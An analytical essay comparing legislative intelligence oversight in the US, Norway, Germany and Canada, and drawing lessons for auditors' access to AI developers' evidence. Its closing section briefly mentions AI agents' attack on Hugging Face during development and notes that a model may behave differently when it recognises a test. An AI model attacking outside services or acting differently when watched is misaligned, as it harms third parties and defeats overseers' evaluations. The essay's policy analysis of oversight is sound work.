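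The argument for restricted briefings is much weaker when a programme lasts for years. Secrecy within Congress did not prevent the leak about warrantless surveillance, because one of the newspaper's sources was a Justice Department lawyer, who later identified himself. Wider knowledge didn't necessarily end a programme either. In 2008, after a long public debate, Congress passed a law that allowed much of the surveillance under a court's supervision, and Rockefeller was one of its main supporters. The administration might have obtained similar authority years earlier if it had asked.

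Defenders also say that leaders who object can go directly to the President. This occasionally seems to work. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the administration had pulled back from a secret plan to influence Iraq's election after Pelosi protested to the White House. But a private objection works only if the President is willing to listen, and Rockefeller and Harman both objected without result. An administration is also more likely to listen when it fears that the objector could rally others.

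Congress's control of money is in principle the strongest of the three defences, but it is hard to use in secret. The CIA can start a covert action with money from a reserve fund Congress has already approved, and generally has to ask for more each year. The eight leaders could urge the committees not to refill the fund, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this would work only if they first told the committees about the operation.

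Rockefeller wrote in his letter that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search for terrorists in large collections of personal data. The public knew about that project, and Congress cut off its funding two months after he wrote, although some of the research continued under classified budgets. But Congress kept funding the NSA's programme, which hardly any of its members knew existed.

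Something similar happened with interrogation. In early 2008, less than eighteen months after the full Senate committee learned the details, Congress voted to limit the CIA to the methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed the bill. By then the press had reported a great deal about the techniques and Democrats had won control of both houses, so wider briefings were not the only cause. But members who could discuss the programme with one another were able to pass a bill to restrict it, which no individual leader had been able to do.

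Outsiders cannot tell how well presidents have followed the Gang of Eight rules. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including whether presidents had given the required reasons for restricting briefings and whether the eight members had ever chosen to inform the full committees.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

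A dispute in 2025 and 2026 showed that even the Gang of Eight may not see the primary evidence. An intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinated the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed, also for political purposes, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

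The complaint went to the intelligence community's inspector general, an internal watchdog. According to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible. If it does, the Director has seven days to forward it to Congress. If it does not, the employee may still take it to the intelligence committees, but must follow security guidance from the Director, who in this case was the person accused.

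The dates below come mainly from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). Whistleblower Aid represents the employee, but its letter quotes the inspector general's account at several points.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completes the complaint, having sent a one-page version in April. |
| 4–6 June | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but can't tell whether they are credible. The employee asks to go to Congress, and Johnson's office requests guidance from Gabbard's. |
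| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still can't assess the second. The employee does not learn of this until February. |
| June onwards | The inspector general's office asks for the guidance at least once a month. |
| Early December | Christopher Fox, the new inspector general and a former Gabbard aide, discusses the complaint with Gabbard. |
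| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves its delivery to Congress. |
| First week of February | Members of the Gang of Eight read a heavily redacted copy, which they must return. They may not take notes. |

The intelligence behind the complaint was an NSA intercept of a call between two foreign nationals discussing someone close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. An intelligence official said that analysts couldn't tell whether the call was gossip or deliberate misinformation. The employee's lawyer said that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her. Gabbard's office said that all her actions were within her legal authority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*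 (2026).

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, accused Gabbard of trying to bury the complaint, and said the law gave her office 21 days to send it. Gabbard called this a lie. She said that she had never possessed the complaint and had first seen it in January, and that the 21-day limit applied only to complaints that were both urgent and credible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. The inspector general's description of the procedure supports her on the deadline.

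It doesn't excuse the lack of guidance, which the employee had a separate right to receive. Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law set no time limit for providing it. Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the classified material, pending Senate confirmations and a government shutdown, but the shutdown began in October, nearly four months after the first request. Gabbard also said that her previous acting general counsel had never told her that the guidance was outstanding. If so, one lawyer's failure to inform her blocked a legal route to Congress for months.

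The two parties still disagreed about the complaint after reading it. Klepper (2026) reported in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* that the Republican chairs of both committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, agreed that it was not credible, and that Cotton suggested its purpose was political. Warner said he couldn't judge its credibility because of the redactions. Cotton and Crawford could cite Johnson's finding on the first allegation, but she had reached no conclusion on the second.

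The leaders then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office replied that it couldn't provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", a president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. In a letter of 24 February, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called this unprecedented, asked whether Trump had personally made the claim, and said that the employee still had no guidance (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). The report's sensitivity alone doesn't easily explain the refusal, because Fox had written that the agency behind it would ordinarily restrict such material to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight, the same leaders who were asking for the report.

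An inspector general can't easily fill such a gap. Fox's office has a legal right of "direct access" to any information it needs, however secret, but the Intelligence Community Inspector General reports that the office has no technical means of reaching most records held by other agencies. The office must often rely on units that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them.

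The complaint led some Democrats to call for Gabbard's resignation. She announced on 22 May 2026 that she was leaving to support her husband, who had a rare bone cancer, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). In August Cotton's committee recommended a bill that would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains. This requirement would set the missing deadline and take control of the guidance away from an accused director, but it would not help members of Congress who, like the Gang of Eight in February, had read a complaint and wanted to see the evidence behind it.

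## What happened when the US Senate read the CIA's own records?

Between 2009 and 2012, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read the CIA's records of its interrogation programme. They found that much of what the agency had said about the programme, first in restricted briefings and later to the full committee, was wrong. But the CIA kept the records on its own computers in its own building, which let it take documents back and eventually search the committee's files.

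### From destroyed tapes to six million pages

In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed the Abu Zubaydah tapes, along with recordings of another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Michael Hayden, by then director of the CIA, told the committee, which had not known the tapes existed, that it could have had them if it had asked. He instead offered it the CIA's written reports on each interrogation, known as cables, and called them "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes.

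Staff from both parties finished reading the cables in early 2009. In a speech to the Senate, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014) said the cables gave "a starkly different picture" from Hayden's testimony. Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, had just become the committee's chair when its members voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to review the whole programme.

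The committee wanted the documents delivered to its own secure offices, as in earlier inquiries. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead proposed a building the agency leased in northern Virginia. Under the terms Feinstein (2014) described in *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*, the CIA would supply a "stand-alone computer system" with a drive for the committee, separate from the agency's networks. The only CIA employees allowed on it would be technicians, who could not share what they saw without the committee's permission.

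In return, the committee's staff could read the records without redactions, including officers' real names and the locations of secret prisons. The committee had said it would subpoena this material, and the agency wanted to avoid a long court case, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015). METR's investigators could not threaten OpenAI with a subpoena.

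The CIA hired outside contractors to read all 6.2 million pages several times before the committee's staff saw them. The contractors looked for documents that were unrelated to the programme or that the President might want to withhold. Feinstein objected that the contractors would not normally have had access to such secrets, while her staff already had full clearance. The documents arrived without an index, so the staff asked the CIA for a search tool.

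The committee approved its study in December 2012 and published a summary two years later. Critics often complained that the study had cost taxpayers $40 million. Feinstein's office replied that the CIA had incurred the "overwhelming majority" of this through its own demands (Government Executive, 2014). VICE News' *The CIA Paid This Contractor $40 Million to Review Torture Documents* supports her office on who paid, using contract papers to show that the agency's contract with one company, Centra Technology, reached $42 million in 2012. The CIA had earlier attributed the whole $40 million to the committee's demands. Once the contract became public, the agency said that a significant portion had paid for unrelated services, but that the breakdown was classified. The cost of the screening is therefore unknown, but the CIA chose to do it and paid for it.

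### Documents that disappeared

In May 2010 the committee's staff noticed they could no longer open some documents. CIA employees at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed technicians, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied this. Feinstein eventually learned that the agency had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. The CIA apologised, and the White House promised it would not happen again.

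The accountability board's report, which puts the total at 926 documents, gives a more innocent explanation. It says a clerical error let the staff see the documents before anyone had checked them for executive privilege, and that the CIA returned most of them after the White House reviewed them. Even if this is right, the CIA could correct its mistake without telling anyone only because it ran the computers, whereas it would have had to ask for the return of papers kept in a Senate safe.

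The White House withheld about 9,400 documents that the committee had known about since 2009. The National Memo's *Despite Vows Of Help, White House Withholds Thousands Of Documents* reports that by March 2014 President Obama had still not formally claimed executive privilege over them. Without a formal claim, the committee had no decision to challenge and could only keep asking for the documents. The study's account of the CIA rests on millions of pages, but readers can't tell how the withheld documents might have changed its account of the White House.

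### The CIA searches the committee's drive

Also in 2010, the committee's staff used the search tool to find drafts of what became known as the Panetta Review. CIA employees had written these summaries to tell Panetta what was in the documents going to the Senate. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged "significant CIA wrongdoing". Most of them later disappeared from the staff's system.

The drafts became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed findings that, according to Feinstein, its own summaries had accepted. Her staff took a printed portion to the committee's safe in Washington. They blacked out the sensitive names themselves, although the 2009 terms required them to submit the pages to the CIA's reviewers first. Feinstein defended this as lawful and necessary, given the agency's history of removing and destroying evidence.

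Feinstein then asked the CIA for the complete review. The agency refused in early January 2014. Its lawyers suspected that the committee's staff already had a copy, so they got technicians to search the committee's side of the network. John Brennan, the CIA's director, told Feinstein about the search on 15 January. In February the agency's acting general counsel reported her staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and his name appears more than 1,600 times in the committee's study.

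Feinstein made the dispute public on 11 March. Two reviews inside the CIA then reached different conclusions. The first was the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The second came from the accountability board, made up of former senator Evan Bayh, a former White House lawyer and three senior CIA officers. The CIA (2015) published and accepted the board's findings.

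| Question | Inspector general, July 2014 | Accountability board, December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the two sides agreed to keep the CIA out? | Yes. Letters from 2009 created a "common understanding" that only technicians would enter the committee's area, to run the network | Not clearly. They had signed nothing and had never settled what to do about a suspected security breach |
| Did the two lawyers and three technicians act properly? | No. They "improperly accessed" the committee's drive | They acted reasonably and deserved no discipline |
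| Did the CIA read the staff's emails? | Yes. Security officers searched them by keyword and read some, after Brennan had ordered a halt | Yes, five of them, none about anything substantive. This was inappropriate, but a mistake |
| Were the technicians honest with investigators? | They showed "a lack of candor" | The evidence was insufficient to say that they were not |
| Was there a basis for reporting Senate staff? | No | The board did not investigate the conduct of Senate staff |

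The board had some good evidence. CIA employees had searched the committee's side for documents before, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to. Users saw a warning at each login to expect monitoring. The network was never truly separate, since both sides' documents were in one database that the agency's technicians could see in full.

But the inspector general's view of the search is more convincing. Panetta's letter of June 2009 had asked for access so that CIA staff could do jobs such as loading and redacting documents, which is very different from finding out what the committee's investigators had been reading. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican after the inspector general reported, according to PBS. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side, according to the official summary reprinted in *On the CIA Inspector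 General's Findings* (Wittes, 2014).

The board's most useful recommendation was that the CIA sign a written agreement covering access for every purpose, including security, before it shares a network with another branch of government. Such an agreement might not have stopped the search, but it would have made the search much harder to call reasonable afterwards.

### What the records showed

The published part of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) sets out 20 findings, many of which compare the agency's statements with its own files.

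| What the CIA said | What its records showed |
|---|---|
| It had detained fewer than 100 people and used "enhanced" techniques on less than a third of them | It had detained at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 |
| Interrogators started with the "least coercive technique possible" (briefing of September 2006) | They often used harsh techniques at once, in combination, for days or weeks |
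| The techniques produced otherwise unavailable information that stopped plots and led to captures | All 20 of the most prominent examples were wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the prisoner had talked before the techniques began |

The CIA had never made a complete list of its prisoners, so even an honest official could have given senators the wrong number. More questions at the briefing would not have corrected it. The committee's staff had to go through the records and count the prisoners themselves.

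They also needed more than the cables Hayden had offered. During one waterboarding session, Abu Zubaydah became "completely unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open, full mouth". CIA medical and legal staff described this in emails, but the cables did not mention it. The inspector general's office had reviewed the videotapes before the CIA destroyed them, and it had not noted the episode either. Recordings of a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions were missing.

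According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report*, the CIA told the committee that its retention policies kept it from producing every email requested, and staff sometimes recovered a missing one from a reply to it. The agency also had almost no detailed records from 2002 for the prison that the study calls COBALT, where a detainee died in November of that year.

The files also showed that, after several senators had objected to the programme in writing, Hayden told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program".

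### A study without interviews

The committee's Republicans said that the study was biased, ignored the circumstances in which the programme began, and relied on no interviews with key witnesses, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). They had withdrawn from the study in 2009, so Democratic staff wrote it alone. The dissenters also said that the CIA had "attempted to keep the Congress informed", and that they had "no doubt" the programme saved lives, a view that KEYT attributes to six of the seven Republican members.

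Feinstein blamed the lack of interviews on a criminal investigation. In August 2009 the Attorney General widened an inquiry into the destroyed tapes to cover the treatment of prisoners. Talking to the committee might then have added to CIA employees' legal risk, and the agency would not instruct them to take part. The Republicans cited the same investigation as their reason for withdrawing.

She argued that the study was still reliable. The records dated from the time of the events, whereas witnesses would have been recalling them years later. CIA leaders had given their side in hearings and in a long written response. The CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme had also interviewed many of the central figures, and the staff had reports of those interviews. Those interviewed included George Tenet, who ran the agency when it took custody of most of the prisoners.

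The CIA's records are good evidence for facts such as the number of prisoners or the date on which one of them first gave a name. They are weaker evidence of what people knew and intended, a gap that Britain's detainee inquiry also had because it was refused witnesses. The Senate study concludes from the records that no CIA officer briefed President Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. But Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had discussed them with Tenet in 2002 and approved them, and a former CIA lawyer's memoir disputes Bush's account. The CIA admitted that its records on the subject were incomplete. Tenet was an obvious person to interview about it, though interviews might not have settled the question.

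The committee may also have had time to ask him. Feinstein writes in her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study that the legal obstacle lasted until the study was largely final. The committee approved the study in December 2012, two years before publication, and staff used some of that time to meet CIA representatives and go through their objections.

In its June 2013 response, the CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly at first but said it had fixed the failures by early 2003. The committee found that the failures continued, though less severely, until the programme ended. It corrected one point in response to the CIA's comments and said the correction did not affect its conclusions. Susan Collins, a Republican member, criticised the study's methods but concluded from it that the CIA had tortured some detainees.

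### Five hundred pages published, 6,700 kept secret

In April 2014 the committee voted to seek publication of the findings and a summary. The administration returned a version on 1 August with 15 percent of the text blacked out. Feinstein said the redactions made the study hard to follow and removed the support for its findings. The Intercept (2014) reported that the CIA denied stalling and blamed the committee's objections for the delay. After four more months and over 400 requests from the committee, the redactions fell to about 7 percent. The roughly 500-page summary came out on 9 December.

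The full study has more than 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. Feinstein decided not to seek its release at the time, because reviewing it would have delayed the summary. She sent copies to the White House, the CIA and other agencies, hoping officials would learn from it. Richard Burr, the Republican who succeeded her as chair in 2015, asked for the copies back. The departments of Justice and State had not unpacked theirs, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Is Still Fighting to Bury the Senate Torture Report* (2016).

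Where the copies are held matters because the Freedom of Information Act covers government agencies but not Congress. The Trump administration returned several to the committee in 2017. The Intercept reports that a journalist then sued the committee, and that in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects the study from forced disclosure because it is a legislative document. Obama had put one copy among his presidential papers, but nobody can request it under the Act until 2029.

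## Does stronger access work better in other democracies?

Norway and Canada have given some of their intelligence overseers much stronger access rights than Britain's committee has, and those overseers have caught agencies breaking the law. But one Canadian agency frustrated its overseer for years while insisting it complied with every request. Germany's constitutional court agreed that parliament had a right to a secret list but let the government withhold it.

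### Norway: inspectors who run their own searches

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services. Sitting members of parliament and people who have worked for the services can't serve on it.

The Oversight Act (reprinted in the EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025*, 2026) lets the committee demand access to archives, registers and premises. The committee decides what it needs to see, and its decision binds the agency. An agency head who disagrees can only lodge a protest, which the committee must publish with its annual report. Current and former staff must testify if the committee summons them, and those who refuse risk a fine or up to a year in prison. If Britain had had a similar rule, ministers could not have kept MI6 witnesses away from the detainee inquiry.

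The committee can also search the agencies' computer systems directly, without revealing what it is looking for. This solves much of the completeness problem, because the agencies don't choose the documents or know which ones the committee wants. US Senate staff could not search the CIA's network with the same privacy.

In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative. Its most serious criticism was of the foreign intelligence service, which had stored the subject lines of emails in bulk. The service may store metadata in bulk, such as who emailed whom and when, but may store the content of messages only for specific targets. It agreed that subject lines are content and that storing them in bulk was unlawful. The committee doesn't say who noticed the problem first, but it found that the service had lacked adequate safeguards and had reacted too slowly.

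Another investigation covered every ruling that Oslo's district court had made, over a limited period, on secret searches, wiretaps and similar measures in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases. The committee found that 91 percent of the police security service's requests concerned prevention, which requires less suspicion than a criminal investigation. Lawmakers had expected preventive measures to be needed only rarely. The high share is hard to reconcile with that expectation, although the number of cases could still be small. The court appoints lawyers to defend the targets' interests without contacting them. These lawyers raised no objection in 84 percent of cases, and every appeal they filed failed. An overseer who read only a few selected files would probably have missed these patterns.

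The committee's access is narrower than the Act's wording suggests. The foreign intelligence service may withhold "particularly sensitive information", including its sources' identities and some operations abroad. The Storting created this exception in 1999 and kept it in 2017, after the committee had asked for clarification, but never wrote it into the Act. According to newsinenglish.no, an earlier chair, Eldbjørg Løwer, complained that the committee had less access to this service's systems than to those of the other services.

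The committee also can't demand ministries' internal documents, and it can summon ministers and their officials only in security clearance matters. It can establish that an agency broke the law, but may struggle to find out whether a minister knew about it.

Even where the committee has a right to search, it needs systems that make searching practical. The foreign intelligence service bought bulk collection software that was not designed for its needs, which made the line between metadata and content harder to enforce. The law requires the service to build in functions for the overseers, which it was still developing in 2025.

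The committee's members work about one day a week and have a permanent secretariat. The committee relies on spot checks, and its capacity was already fully used in 2019, according to the EOS Committee's *Consultation submission new intelligence service act* (2019). It also relies partly on complaints. In one case, the airline Norwegian complained that an officer of the police security service had used a customs agency's code to look up passengers in the airline's systems. The committee concluded that the service had greatly overstepped its powers, according to newsinenglish.no.

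### Germany: one man reads the list

Germany's permanent overseer, the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, consists of members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. It can demand files, question staff and enter the agencies' premises, but its rights cover only information over which the German agencies have authority, which can exclude material from a foreign partner. The Bundestag can also set up temporary committees of inquiry, which have a constitutional right to evidence. One of these committees was a party to the country's best-known dispute over access.

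In 2013 the press reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had helped the American NSA spy on Germans and on European Union offices. The BND had searched traffic from an internet hub using "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses, that the NSA supplied. In March 2014 the Bundestag set up an inquiry, which asked for the lists of selectors to find out what the BND had known about American spying on German targets. The government refused to hand them over without American consent.

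As a compromise, the government let one person read the lists. The governing parties chose Kurt Graulich, a former judge of the Federal Administrative Court. He spent four months examining the rejected and suspicious selectors and reported to the inquiry in October 2015 without revealing private targets, according to the blog electro-spaces (2019). Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, went to court to get the lists.

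The Federal Constitutional Court accepted much of their case (*In the particular case of NSA selector lists*, 2016). It held that the right to receive files is at the core of parliament's right of inquiry and that this right covered the lists. Germany's promise of secrecy to the United States could not by itself override the right, because only constitutional grounds can limit it. Graulich's report had not satisfied the right either.

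The judges weighed the two sides' interests and ruled for the government. The constitution also obliges the state to protect people's lives, including from terrorism, and the judges accepted that German agencies need foreign partners to do this. The United States had made clear that it regarded the inquiry as an outsider. The government predicted that handing over the lists would seriously damage cooperation, and the judges gave it wide latitude in such predictions. They reasoned that even a temporary loss of cooperation could leave an intolerable gap in security.

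The judges weighed this danger against a benefit they considered modest. The government had already told the inquiry what the cooperation focused on, how the agencies compiled and filtered the selectors, and how many the BND had rejected. The judges thought the names of individual targets were more of "general and political interest" than necessary for the inquiry's work.

That last step is the weakest part of the decision. The names could have been some of the best evidence of whether the BND should have noticed that it was helping to spy on Germany's friends. A count of rejected selectors shows how often the filter worked, but not what got past it. However, the judges relied on how much else the government had disclosed, so it might well have lost if it had withheld the lists and explained nothing.

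The G 10 committee, a separate body that supervises interceptions, had also gone to court for the list. It lost on technical grounds, according to the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016).

An appointed expert is better than a briefing, because the expert reads primary evidence, and one more reader adds little to the risk of a leak. But the parties that chose Graulich supported the government under investigation. Members of the inquiry couldn't check how he had classified the selectors or whether he had overlooked something, and they couldn't go back to the lists when a witness said something new. Letting the opposition appoint a second reader would have answered much of this criticism at little extra risk.

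### Canada: a right to nearly everything

Canada has two main overseers with different rights. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) was created in 2017, and the Prime Minister appoints its members from both houses of Parliament. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has up to seven appointed members and almost 100 staff, who examine whether the agencies act lawfully and reasonably.

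In Canada, a minister can stop the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) from reviewing a continuing operation, or refuse it certain operational information, if the minister decides that national security would suffer. NSICOP must publish how often each happens, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no cases of either. That is encouraging, but an election dissolved the committee during the year, and its replacement met only ten times. The count also leaves out material that the law never lets NSICOP see, such as cabinet confidences. A review of NSICOP's founding law is three years overdue, and the committee wants parliament to consider improving its access as part of that review.

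NSIRA is entitled to all information that departments hold, including secret legal advice, except cabinet confidences, and no minister can edit its reports, according to NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It has still had a long dispute with the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications. NSIRA wanted direct access to some of CSE's databanks so it could run its own queries and check what CSE told it. Internal NSIRA records from 2021 describe "a larger culture of resisting and impeding" reviews at CSE. Slow replies added about three months to a typical review, according to CKPG Today's *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service* (2023). CSE said it had complied with all of NSIRA's requests, and one of its deputy chiefs attributed the problems to "growing pains".

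A pilot scheme began in March 2023. CSE described it as "independent access to CSE files related to NSIRA reviews". NSIRA called it "limited direct access" to CSE's main store of corporate documents, not the databanks it had asked for. An overseer can read staff descriptions of an interception programme in a document store, but needs the operational data to check whether they are correct.

NSIRA had a much easier time at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage. According to the *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2022* (2023), NSIRA staff had offices and building passes at CSIS headquarters and searched the databases themselves. CSIS generally answered requests in a reasonable time.

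NSIRA has the same legal rights over both agencies, so the difference must lie in how the agencies applied them. One of NSIRA's predecessors had long reviewed CSIS's domestic work and another had long reviewed CSE's work, so past experience of review doesn't clearly explain the difference. Direct access may have prevented delays, since staff who can look something up don't have to wait for a reply. Or CSIS may have been more cooperative, and therefore both granted direct access and answered promptly. NSIRA also reported that the foreign ministry and the border agency gave it sensitive files without direct access, so an overseer doesn't always need direct access.

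Where NSIRA can't search for information itself, it sends follow-up requests to check that what it received is complete. It repeatedly had to do this with the federal police because their files might be incomplete. It also tells readers how far it could verify its information, and now assesses each agency on matters such as how promptly and how well it answers, and the access it gives to systems and people. When delays persist, NSIRA sends a warning letter that it may publish with its final report. It sent five in 2022, three of them to CSE. The border agency promptly resolved some delays once it learned that a letter was coming.

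A right of access can't produce a record that nobody made. When the border agency's officers read through flight lists to pick out air passengers for closer checks, they didn't write down their reasons, so NSIRA couldn't verify that they had used the passengers' data for lawful purposes.

The law gives NSIRA the right to information, but in practice it still has to argue for it. NSIRA saw progress in 2024 but also met "institutional resistance" to its access rights, and it complained of excessive demands for redactions in every file that went through Canada's freedom of information process. It escalates disputes to ministers "with mixed results".

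### Did stronger rights produce more findings?

The table compares the four bodies' access.

| | Norway: EOS Committee | Germany: NSA inquiry | Canada: NSICOP | Canada: NSIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the overseers? | Seven part-time members from outside parliament, with a secretariat | Members of parliament | Members of both houses | Up to seven appointed members and almost 100 staff |
| What may they see? | The services' archives, systems and premises | Evidence relevant to the inquiry | Information relevant to their reviews, with exceptions | Everything except cabinet confidences |
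| Who may refuse? | The foreign intelligence service, for "particularly sensitive" information | The government, subject to a constitutional court | Ministers, on national security grounds | Nobody, in law |
| What has limited them in practice? | Time, and no right to ministries' papers | American objections | Elections and legal exclusions | Delays, incomplete answers and limited direct access |

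The oversight bodies with the strongest access rights have found wrongdoing. In January 2026 NSIRA published its conclusion that CSE had broken the law by directing its activities at a Canadian, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Cyberspy agency breached law by directing actions at Canadian* (2026). The finding came from a review of how CSE and CSIS work together. NSIRA's predecessors could each examine only one of those agencies, so neither could have followed a case between them. NSIRA's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists a review of that cooperation as complete, so the finding apparently took more than two years to reach the public. In May 2026 another NSIRA report found that CSIS had not fully informed its minister about possibly illegal acts by its employees, according to CFJC Today's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* (2026).

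The number of findings is a poor way to compare these bodies. NSIRA's reviews in 2024 produced 67 findings and 45 recommendations, but a finding can be about something as serious as a crime or as minor as a training course. The EOS Committee believes that its right of access probably deters misconduct. If so, a stronger right could lead to fewer findings, and a low number could mean either that an agency obeys the law or that it is badly inspected.

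Counting accepted recommendations is no better a way to tell whether access works. The government fully accepted five of the seven recommendations in NSICOP's 2025 report on access to private communications and partly accepted the other two. But several of the seven would give the police and CSIS new powers or protect their techniques, and a government might well want those changes anyway.

Comparisons within one country are more informative because fewer other things differ. Britain's committee reached very different conclusions about rendition before and after it gained access to original files. In Canada, NSIRA worked faster at the agency that let it search records. Both cases suggest that stronger access works better, although lawsuits had also helped the British committee, and the two Canadian agencies, CSE and CSIS, do different work.

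Overseers in different countries differ in money, time and expertise as well as access, so it is hard to isolate the effect of access. Norway's EOS Committee spent about NOK 52 million in 2025, roughly £3.8 million, while Britain's parliamentary committee had less than £1.5 million to oversee much larger agencies. But the two committees don't do the same job, because Britain also has a separate body of inspectors. In Australia, members of the parliamentary intelligence committee can't use their own staff for its work and depend on a small secretariat, according to The Strategist's *Further reforms required for parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies*.

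Trust is harder to measure, and it can strengthen or weaken oversight. An agency that trusts its overseers may show them more, but overseers who value their privileged access may stop asking awkward questions. In *Parliamentary Oversight of Intelligence Agencies*, Bochel and Defty warn that members can be "seduced" by such access, and that most have little experience of intelligence. If an agency and its overseer rarely clash, the agency may be behaving well or the overseer may have become less critical.

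### Did the feared leaks happen?

Germany has the clearest example of a leak from an inquiry's files. In December 2016, weeks after the court's decision, WikiLeaks published more than 2,400 documents that the government had supplied to the NSA inquiry. Nobody has publicly established whether a member, an employee or a hacker was responsible. The leak supports the government's caution about sending files to a parliament, but it doesn't justify refusing to let members read them in a secure room at the agency, as NSIRA's staff read files at CSIS.

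The larger fear in the German case was that the United States would stop sharing intelligence. The government's refusal left that fear untested, but Canada offers some evidence against it. NSIRA's legal right of access makes no exception for allies' secrets, and Canada still belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance that includes the United States. But NSIRA is a permanent agency with a professional staff, and it meets regularly with review bodies from the alliance's other countries. American officials might have reacted differently to a temporary committee of politicians investigating the NSA itself.

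## What do the intelligence committees' experiences imply for AI audit access?

The case for applying the intelligence committees' experience to AI audits has three premises: the overseen body holds nearly all the evidence, some of its secrecy is justified, and the public has to take the overseer's word for what the evidence contains. Where all three are true, an arrangement that let the CIA withhold awkward facts from senators would probably let an AI developer withhold awkward facts from an auditor.

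Developers control most of the evidence about what happens before a model's release. For example, only OpenAI could supply the transcripts of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Developers have less control over evidence about released models, which anyone can query. They also have real secrets, but the same document may contain both a secret and a sign of danger. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's redactions also left public readers of METR's study unable to check the study's reasoning.

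Brundage and colleagues take their models from other fields, including financial auditing and arms control verification. Intelligence oversight adds several decades of evidence about what happens when an agency refuses to give its overseers access.

### Where the comparison is weaker

Political pressure is probably less effective against companies than against intelligence agencies, and legal penalties are more effective. A legislature can threaten an agency's budget but not a private company's, and a developer can sue a regulator or keep a product out of a country whose rules it dislikes. But a developer has no minister who can veto disclosure on its behalf. British ministers faced no legal penalty for withholding papers about the killing of Reyaad Khan, whereas a company that refuses a request from the European Commission risks a heavy fine.

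Auditors can also test a model directly, asking it the same question a thousand times if necessary, whereas senators could not rerun an interrogation. This makes auditors much less dependent on company records for learning what a released model can do. Testing a released model helps less with earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which supports this argument. Unlike an old document, which stays the same whoever reads it, a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test.

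Voters can remove members of Parliament or Congress, but AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are unelected. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Such ties don't make a measurement wrong, but people who distrust an auditor cannot replace it. Norway's parliament elects overseers who are not serving politicians, and a legislature could appoint AI auditors in the same way. The auditors could then establish the facts and leave elected officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

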